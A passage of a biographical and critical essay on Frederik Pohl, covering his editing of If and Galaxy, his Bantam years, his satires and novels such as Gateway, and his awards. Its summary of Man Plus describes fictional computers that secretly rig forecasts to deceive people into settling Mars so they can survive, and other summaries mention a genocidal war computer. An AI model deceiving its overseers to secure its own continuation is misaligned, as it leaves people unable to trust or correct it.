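*If* paid one cent a word, twice what Pohl had offered in 1940 but a third of *Galaxy*'s top rate. He kept the better stories for *Galaxy* and used *If* for adventure stories, new writers and his own whims.

A letter from a reader, Clayton Hamlin, prompted Pohl to promise, on a whim, a story by a new writer in every issue of *If*. The first of these "*If* firsts" was Joseph Green's "Once Around Arcturus" in September 1962. The promise cost little to keep, because beginners were glad to get a cent a word, and it gave unpublished writers a reason to try *If*.

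The best known of the firsts is Larry Niven's "The Coldest Place", from December 1964. Its plot depends on the dark side of Mercury being the coldest place there is. Astronomers then found that Mercury has no permanently dark side, and Niven later admitted that the story was out of date almost immediately. Pohl kept buying Niven's stories, and "Neutron Star" won a Hugo less than three years after that first sale.

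*If* also published famous writers. It serialized three Heinlein novels, *Podkayne of Mars*, *Farnham's Freehold* and *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. In the last of these, the computer that runs a colony on the Moon becomes conscious, makes friends with its repairman and helps him plan a revolt against Earth. *If* also ran Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer built for war has wiped out humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Pohl persuaded E. E. Smith to write a new novel in the *Skylark* series, which Smith had started in the 1920s, and printed the first story A. E. van Vogt had sold in fourteen years.

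Both magazines were losing money when Pohl took over, and *If* was the first to make a profit. In his memoir, he wrote that he had enjoyed editing *If* more than *Galaxy*: "What was fun for me seemed to be fun for them."

### Why *If* won the Hugos

*If* won the Hugo for best professional magazine in 1966, 1967 and 1968. *Galaxy* never won it under Pohl, although its stories won eight Hugos in his years, while those in *If* won three. *Galaxy* was nominated for its 1967 issues but lost to *If*, according to Author Wars' online bibliography *Galaxy Magazine*.

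*Frederik Pohl and the Galaxy/IF era* (2009) attributes this to Heinlein's popularity, but that can't be the whole explanation. Each award covers the previous year, and only the first instalment of *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* appeared in 1965, in time for the 1966 award. The rest ran in 1966 and surely helped with the 1967 award, but *If* won again in 1968, for a year with no Heinlein serial.

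SF Encyclopedia suggests the returning veterans as another reason, along with the series in *If*, such as Keith Laumer's comic stories about the diplomat Retief and Fred Saberhagen's about the Berserkers, machines programmed to destroy all life. Readers grow attached to a magazine when familiar characters keep returning. *If* was also monthly from July 1964, while *Galaxy* was bimonthly until mid-1968, so voters saw *If* twice as often.

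The voters probably mattered most. They were fans, and *If* was much more fannish than *Galaxy*, so they could feel that it was their magazine even if they admired *Galaxy* more. *If* had a friendly letter column, which *Galaxy* lacked, and from 1966 to 1968 Lin Carter wrote a column for it explaining fandom to newcomers. Mike Ashley thinks Pohl wanted to attract the young viewers whom *Star Trek* and *Doctor Who* had brought to science fiction, which would also explain the monsters on the covers.

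SF Encyclopedia says that *If* became the more popular of the two. *Galaxy* sold more copies of each issue throughout, but *If* sold more over a year, with twelve issues totalling roughly 770,000 copies, compared with about 440,000 for six issues of *Galaxy*. *If* had an average paid circulation of 63,930 in 1966, according to Author Wars' *If, March 1967*, and was selling about 67,000 copies an issue by 1968.

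### The companion magazines

Pohl had wanted both magazines to be monthly much earlier. Late in 1962 Guinn agreed, then changed his mind and started a third magazine instead. *Worlds of Tomorrow*, which Pohl also edited, ran from April 1963 until 1967, when *If* absorbed it. Philip K. Dick's *Martian Time-Slip* first appeared there, under the title "All We Marsmen". Some histories call *Worlds of Tomorrow* profitable, but Pohl, who was in a better position to know, said in 1967 that it had lost $15,000.

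*International Science Fiction*, which printed stories in translation, sold very badly and closed after two issues in 1967 and 1968.

### The sale of 1969

By the March 1969 issue of *Galaxy*, Pohl had a small staff, with Lester del Rey as managing editor and Judy-Lynn Benjamin as associate editor. That month Guinn sold all his magazines to Arnold Abramson's Universal Publishing and Distributing while Pohl was at a science fiction symposium in Rio de Janeiro. In one account he heard the news there, but in another, which seems to come from his memoir and is therefore more likely, he found out when he returned to the office. He had been thinking for some time about going back to writing, and he resigned within days.

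The May issues were his last. The new owners kept him on the masthead as "editor emeritus", a title they invented so that he wouldn't go to a competitor. Ejler Jakobsson, from the company's book department, took over as editor.

Circulation then fell by about a third at both magazines. *Galaxy* went from 75,300 in the year to October 1968 to 51,479 in the next, and *If* from over 67,000 to under 45,000. Trouble with distribution, and the issues both magazines skipped in the summer of 1969, probably contributed more to the fall than Pohl's departure did. He had edited more than half of the second year's issues, and Jakobsson started with a large stock of stories that Pohl had bought.

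The critic John Clute considers *Galaxy* the leading magazine in the field until Pohl left it. Pohl's biographer Michael Page told Middletown Public Library that Pohl was in many ways as important an editor as John W. Campbell, especially in the 1960s. Gardner Dozois called Pohl "quite probably the best SF magazine editor who ever lived", a line that the University of Illinois Press uses to advertise Page's book. Dozois had reason to be grateful, since he made his first sale to Pohl's *If* in 1966, but he also knew the job, having edited *Asimov's Science Fiction* for nearly twenty years.

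Pohl was good at spotting writers and getting the best out of them, and he did it for less money than Campbell or Gold. Campbell changed how his writers thought about science fiction, and Gold did something similar in the 1950s, but Pohl did not set out to do this.

### Ace and Bantam

In the early 1970s Pohl was briefly executive editor of Ace Books, the paperback publisher where his old friend Donald Wollheim had built up the science fiction list. He was then science fiction editor at Bantam for much of the decade, while writing novels of his own again.

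A bad story in *If* took up only a few pages of an issue, but a paperback novel had to sell on its own. Samuel R. Delany's *Dhalgren*, which reached the Bantam office in two cartons, is about a drifter who can't remember his name and wanders through a ruined American city. It ran to more than 800 pages and had very little plot. The other editors called it "Fred's Folly" and joked that Pohl would lose his job over it. Bantam published it in 1975, and Page says it sold about a million copies.

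The same year Pohl published Joanna Russ's *The Female Man*, an angry and funny feminist novel in which four versions of one woman, from four worlds, meet and compare their lives. One of them comes from a world without men. The novelist Walter Jon Williams (2013), in *Grand Master*, doubted that any other publisher would have accepted either book, and noted that both made Bantam a lot of money.

Pohl once received a strange, half-fantastic novel about the Vietnam War. He thought it would work better as a realistic novel and passed it to a colleague. It became Gustav Hasford's *The Short-Timers*, which Stanley Kubrick filmed as *Full Metal Jacket*.

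## What did he write alone, and how was he honoured?

Pohl kept writing his own fiction through all these jobs. Around 1950 he dropped the pen name James MacCreigh and began to take his writing seriously again. Over the next decade he made his reputation with short satires, many of them for *Galaxy*.

### Satires of the 1950s

H. L. Gold came up with the idea for Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (April 1954). According to OverDrive, Gold offered it to nearly all his regular writers, and everyone, including Pohl, told him that nobody would believe it. In the story, robots produce so much that everyone has a quota of goods to consume. The poor have the largest quotas and struggle through enormous meals in enormous mansions, while the rich are allowed to live in a single room, perhaps without a car. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), the hero, Morey Fry, can work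 only one day a week because consuming takes up the other six.

Morey escapes by setting the robots to consume the goods as well as make them. A reviewer on the Ansible site finds this implausible even by the story's own rules and asks why nobody had thought of it before. The complaint is fair, but the joke works without the ending because it makes shopping look like hard labour. Economic Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016) quotes the scholar M. J. Ryder, who argues that Pohl used his knowledge of marketing to show people behaving like machines without any help from machines. In 1983 Pohl built the story into a book, *Midas World*. It also includes "The Man Who Ate the World" (1956), about a poor consumer missed by the robot plan who, according to Kirkus Reviews, "attempts to consume the world".

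"The Tunnel Under the World" (1955) is much darker. Guy Burckhardt, an office worker in the town of Tylerton, wakes on 15 June from a dream about an explosion. All day people press unfamiliar brands on him. The next morning is 15 June again, and a truck with loudspeakers is blaring advertisements for Feckle Freezers in his street. Only one other person, a man called Swanson, notices the repetition. Burckhardt remembers only because he fell asleep under a boat in his cellar, where the crews who wipe the town's memory each night failed to find him.

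Burckhardt works out that somebody is using Tylerton to test advertising. He shoots at the man in charge, Dorchin, but hits a young woman instead and sees copper wire in the wound. She is a robot, and she tells him that he is one too. The explosion was real and killed 21,000 people. Dorchin copied the minds of the dead into machines and rebuilt their town, because an entire American community that forgets everything at midnight is worth a fortune to advertisers. The woman explains that the dead are easier to copy than the living because "the dead can't say no". Burckhardt walks out to fetch the FBI and finds himself on the edge of a table, because the robots and their town are tiny. In the last scene it is 15 June again, and the truck is now broadcasting for a political party.

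According to SF Encyclopedia, Pohl's early solo novels lack the vitality of his work with Kornbluth. *Slave Ship* came out in 1957, *Drunkard's Walk* in 1960 and *A Plague of Pythons* in 1965, followed in 1969 by *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, in which Charles Forrester dies in a fire in 1969 and is frozen until doctors revive him in 2527. He believes he is rich until he discovers how much inflation has raised prices. People remember the novel for the "joymaker", a portable device that everyone carries, linked to a central computer, which handles messages and looks things up. Pohl got the idea partly from time-sharing, then a new arrangement in which many people used one large computer from separate terminals.

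In a 1968 afterword to *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, Pohl apologised for setting the story so far ahead. He doubted that the future it described would take five centuries to arrive, and added, "Perhaps not even five decades." Apple launched the iPhone 39 years later, as From the Heart of Europe's *The Age of the Pussyfoot, by Frederik Pohl* points out, and Pohl lived to see it.

### Why the novels got better

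SF Encyclopedia describes "a sharp improvement" in Pohl's longer work after he stopped editing full time. The improvement first appeared in two long stories of 1972, "The Gold at the Starbow's End" and "The Merchants of Venus".

Having more time can't be the whole explanation, because he was an editor at Ace and then at Bantam for much of the 1970s. He also wrote four pages every day, wherever he was and however he felt, whether they took half an hour or sixteen hours. When he gave up the habit at eighty, he said he had kept to it for forty years or more, which would mean he started by about the time he took over *Galaxy*.

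Michael Page gave Middletown Public Library a better explanation of why Pohl's best novels came in the 1970s. He said that Pohl had been an editor first and a writer second, but in that decade put writing first and used what editing had taught him. Pohl had learned especially from the New Wave, the 1960s writers who brought experimental prose and more psychology into science fiction. The dates support Page. Pohl published *Dhalgren* and *The Female Man* at Bantam in 1975, and his own two best novels came out in the next two years.

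### *Man Plus*

In *Man Plus* (1976), the American government turns an astronaut, Roger Torraway, into a cyborg who can live on Mars, because computer forecasts show that the Earth is heading for a ruinous war unless people settle there. As surgeons give him artificial skin, huge faceted eyes and wings that collect sunlight for power, his marriage falls apart. His new senses take in far more than a brain can handle, so a computer on his back controls what he perceives.

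The narrator of *Man Plus* says "we" throughout, and the reader learns only late in the book that the speakers are the world's computers, which have secretly become conscious. They rigged the forecasts because they wanted a second home in case human beings destroyed the first. Torraway has given up his body because of a threat they exaggerated. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel "effectively cynical", which seems right, though Pohl is also sympathetic to Torraway and takes his misery seriously. The novel won the Nebula.

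### *Gateway*

"The Merchants of Venus" had introduced the Heechee, aliens who left tunnels and machines under the surface of Venus long ago before disappearing. In *Gateway* (1977), which *Galaxy* serialised before the book came out, people have found an asteroid full of Heechee spaceships. The ships still fly faster than light, but nobody can read the controls. Prospectors climb in, pick a setting and go wherever the ship takes them. Some come back with a discovery that makes them rich for life. Others run out of food on the way or arrive somewhere that kills them, and many ships never return. Brown (2019), in *Frederik Pohl’s Masterpiece*, rates the odds as worse than Russian roulette with half the chambers loaded.

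People volunteer because life on Earth is miserable. The planet is overcrowded and polluted, and much of its food comes from oil shale. Robinette Broadhead works in the shale mines until he wins a lottery and spends the money on a one-way trip to the asteroid. James Sallis, in a line quoted by the Los Angeles Times, described Pohl's characters as people "shoved to the margins who then volunteer for the arena". Broadhead does volunteer, but once he arrives he is so frightened that he puts off his first flight for as long as he can. He falls in love with Klara, a prospector who has also lost her nerve.

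The chapters about the asteroid alternate with others set years later in New York, where Broadhead is rich, has the best medical care money can buy, and is in analysis. His analyst is a computer program he calls Sigfrid von Shrink. He insults it, lies to it and changes the subject, and it patiently brings him back. Brown finds the sessions convincing and funny, since human analysts can seem robotic to their patients. Between the chapters, Pohl inserted single pages of material such as contracts, small ads, letters and lectures. Some reproduce the program's output while it listens to Broadhead. Alien Soup's *An Old Friend* calls these inserted pages the most interesting part of the book.

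The reader knows from the first page that Broadhead survived and got rich, and reads on to find out why he feels so guilty. On his last trip, two ships were trapped beside a black hole. The crews tried to use one ship to push the other free, and in the confusion Broadhead alone escaped, with the reward for the whole expedition. Time passes so slowly near the hole that for Klara it is still the moment when he left her. When he finally admits this, he asks Sigfrid whether it calls such pain living. The program answers that it does, and that it envies him.

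Kirkus Reviews (1977) praised the "wonderfully original" story of analyst and patient in *Gateway* but thought the ending out of proportion. The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *Absentee aliens* (2011), calls the book a character study that could only happen in this invented universe, because no ordinary life could give a man this reason for guilt. She is less happy about the women, who teach, explore and take risks, but nearly all of whom sleep with Broadhead if they have a name. Walton partly excuses this because he is a damaged man describing his own life. Terry Bisson, another novelist, finds the book's scorn for capitalism familiar from Pohl's earlier work but its psychology new.

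Pohl thought *Gateway* his best work, and SF Encyclopedia says it almost certainly is. He wrote more about its aliens, the Heechee, in *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon* (1980), *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984), *The Annals of the Heechee* (1987), a book of stories in 1990 and *The Boy Who Would Live Forever* (2004). The sequels explain who the Heechee were and why they left. Walton preferred not knowing, and believes the weaker sequels have harmed the first book's reputation. Pohl had the Heechee hide inside a black hole, which later physics ruled out. In the last book he apologised and asked readers to treat that part as fantasy, according to SFScope's *Author/editor/agent Frederik Pohl Dies*.

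### The later novels

In *Jem* (1979), rival power blocs from Earth colonise an inhabited planet and bring their quarrels with them. Page considers the novel the best example of Pohl's Cold War fiction. It won a National Book Award in the only year the prize had a science fiction category.

*The Years of the City* (1984) is a set of linked stories about the future of New York. Pohl had complained that science fiction writers rarely offered anything constructive about the near future, and he tried to do better in this book. It won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, a juried prize for the year's best science fiction novel, which *Gateway* had also won.

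He published about a novel a year until the late 1990s, and critics liked some much more than others. SF Encyclopedia calls *The Cool War* (1981) less successful than *Jem*. It describes the 1994 sequel to *Man Plus*, written with Thomas T. Thomas, as "rather less impressive" than the original, and finds a certain flatness of feeling in the three Eschaton novels of 1996 to 1999. Pohl's last novel, *All the Lives He Led* (2011), is set around Pompeii in 2079 and came out when he was 91. According to SF Encyclopedia, he was not fully engaged in it. But Page recommends *Chernobyl* (1987), a novel outside science fiction for which Pohl interviewed some of the scientists and engineers involved in the disaster.

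### What he thought science fiction was for

People often defend science fiction by citing successful predictions like the joymaker, but Pohl didn't think much of the argument. In a 1973 lecture, *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, he attributed them to luck, since writers had described tens of thousands of inventions and some were bound to become real.

He also argued that an accurate prediction would be useless. If a fortune-teller tells you that a truck will kill you as you leave her shop, and she is certain to be right, the warning doesn't help you. It helps only if you can still step out of the way, and in that case the future was not fixed and she could not have known it. Forecasts are therefore worth having only when they are incomplete or unreliable. He said science fiction offers "a mail order catalog of possible alternate futures", from which people can choose the ones they want and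 try to bring them about.

Research institutes such as the RAND Corporation were also drawing up alternative futures, but Pohl believed that novelists were better at foreseeing side effects. He imagined a RAND researcher and a science fiction writer listening to the Sermon on the Mount. The researcher might foresee St Peter's basilica and perhaps the crusades, but only the writer would foresee the Spanish Inquisition, or bingo at the local church on Thursday nights.

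His own example was *The Space Merchants*. Twenty years on, he did not think advertising had come much closer to running people's lives, but the polluted air and ruined rivers that he and Kornbluth had used as background were already real. He thought the novel had lasted because the background had come true but the main warning had not, so there was still something to guard against.

In Locus' *Chasing Science* (2000) he described the method as taking the world apart, replacing some of the pieces and starting it up again to see what happens. "The Midas Plague" fits this description because it keeps the class system but reverses who has to own things. He claimed he never did research. He read about science for pleasure and used whatever he remembered, and he cheerfully admitted he had understood about one word in ten of a lecture on string theory.

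Pohl argued directly about the environment in *Our Angry Earth: A Ticking Ecological Time Bomb* (1991), a nonfiction book he wrote with Isaac Asimov. According to Page, the book mattered a great deal to Pohl, who wanted people to pay serious attention to what they were doing to the planet.

### "Souls in Silicon"

In *Souls in Silicon*, Pohl and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1993) took up the idea of copying a mind into a machine, which Pohl had used in "The Tunnel Under the World". The article appeared in the magazine *Omni* that November. It is half story and half explanation, and it addresses the reader as a patient of nearly ninety with six months to live.

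Surgeons open the patient's skull and expose the corpus callosum, the bundle of half a billion fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They slide in a fine comb with a hundred thousand teeth, each carrying a hundred thousand contacts, so that every fibre touches at least one contact. At first the attached computer only relays and monitors the signals. Over months it builds a model of the patient's mind. Then it begins to add its own messages, and as the brain fails it takes over one function after another. When the body dies, the mind continues in the computer.

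Pohl and Moravec thought this might happen 20 to 50 years later, between 2013 and 2043. They called it "a good gambling bet" if it was possible at all, but they acknowledged obstacles. The corpus callosum does not directly reach some important parts of the brain, including the brainstem and the cerebellum. Nerve signals are partly chemical, so nobody can simply solder a wire to them, and nobody knew what the connection would look like.

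They say much less about whether the program would be the same person or only a good copy. They simply declare that "It is you" and go on to food, sex and a job exploring Pluto. The gradual takeover makes this easier to accept, since the machine doesn't replace the patient at any single moment, but it doesn't settle whether the program is the same person.

The article is far more cheerful than the 1955 story, in which the copied people belong to whoever owns the equipment. Pohl and Moravec mention that problem only in a joke that the patient has eternity as long as he pays his utility bills. Pohl had already given the same afterlife to Broadhead, who dies in *Heechee Rendezvous* and continues as a program.

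### Counting the awards

Sources disagree about how many major awards Pohl won, mostly because they count different things. These are his Hugos and Nebulas, with the Grand Master award, by the year of the ceremony:

| Year | Award | For |
|---|---|---|
| 1966, 1967, 1968 | Hugo, professional magazine | *If*, as editor |
| 1973 | Hugo, short story (a tie) | "The Meeting", with Kornbluth |
| 1977 | Nebula, novel | *Man Plus* |
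| 1978 | Nebula, novel | *Gateway* |
| 1978 | Hugo, novel | *Gateway* |
| 1986 | Hugo, short story | "Fermi and Frost" |
| 1993 | Grand Master | Lifetime's work |
| 2010 | Hugo, fan writer | His blog |

Pohl won seven Hugos in all, three for editing and four for writing. *Gateway* was his only novel to win one, although Brown credits him with two. "Fermi and Frost", about nuclear winter, was the only short story he wrote alone that won.

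He won two Nebulas. Some sources list three because they include the Grand Master award, which SFWA presents at the same ceremony. Two is the better count because members vote on the Nebulas but not on the Grand Master award.

The shared ceremony probably also explains why Locus's obituary and some other sources date the Grand Master award to 1992. Each spring SFWA gives out Nebulas for work published the year before, and many lists use the earlier year. *Man Plus* can therefore be listed as the Nebula winner for 1976 or 1977, and the Grand Master award, which Pohl received in spring 1993, can be listed under 1992.

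The Science Fiction Hall of Fame inducted Pohl in 1998. In 2009 he received the Eaton Award for lifetime achievement and an honorary diploma from Brooklyn Technical High School, which he had left at seventeen.

### The memoir and the blog

Pohl published his memoir, *The Way the Future Was*, in 1978. It includes much of the commentary he had written for *The Early Pohl* (1976), a collection of his first stories. Nicoll (2025), in *Strange Things Happen*, recommends the memoir as an introduction to American science fiction from the 1930s to the late 1960s, because Pohl had done so many of the jobs in the field. The memoir's tone is dry, and Pohl often makes fun of himself.

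The memoir is excellent evidence for what the work was like and how Pohl felt about it. It is less reliable on his quarrels, in which he was seldom neutral, and on the failure of his agency, for which the letters James Gunn wrote at the time are a better source. Pohl was also recalling some events forty years later. In 2000, when a new Heechee book seemed likely to contradict the earlier ones, he thought of adding a foreword to say that history depends on people's recollections, "which change with time", a warning that would also suit the memoir. Because the memoir stops around the end of his magazine career, it contains little about *Man Plus* or *Gateway*.

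In 2009 he started a blog, *The Way the Future Blogs*, where he wrote about old friends, science, fandom and politics, on which he was well to the left. Fancyclopedia 3's entry on the blog says that he wrote for it until the day he died. Many of the posts were drafts for an enlarged edition of his memoir, but he never finished the new edition.

Pohl, who lived in Palatine, Illinois, outside Chicago, went into hospital with breathing trouble on the morning of 2 September 2013 and died that afternoon, aged 93. That day was the last of the year's world science fiction convention. *On learning of the death of Frederik Pohl* (Walton, 2013) describes a hotel bar full of writers, editors and fans falling silent when somebody read out the news.

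Pohl's widow, Elizabeth Anne Hull, and Leah Zeldes, who managed his blog, continued it for a time with pieces he had left. By May 2020 the blog was offline and available only through the Internet Archive. Hull had talked about combining the posts with the memoir in a new edition, but Page did not know what had become of the plan.

The University of Illinois Press published Page's book, *Frederik Pohl*, in 2015 and calls it the first study of its kind. It covers Pohl's work as an agent and editor as well as his fiction, and Page visited Pohl at home a few months before Pohl died. But it is a critical study of moderate scope, and Page did not have the chance to go through all of Pohl's papers. Page once discussed writing what Hull called a "full biography", but by 2020 he had moved on to other projects.
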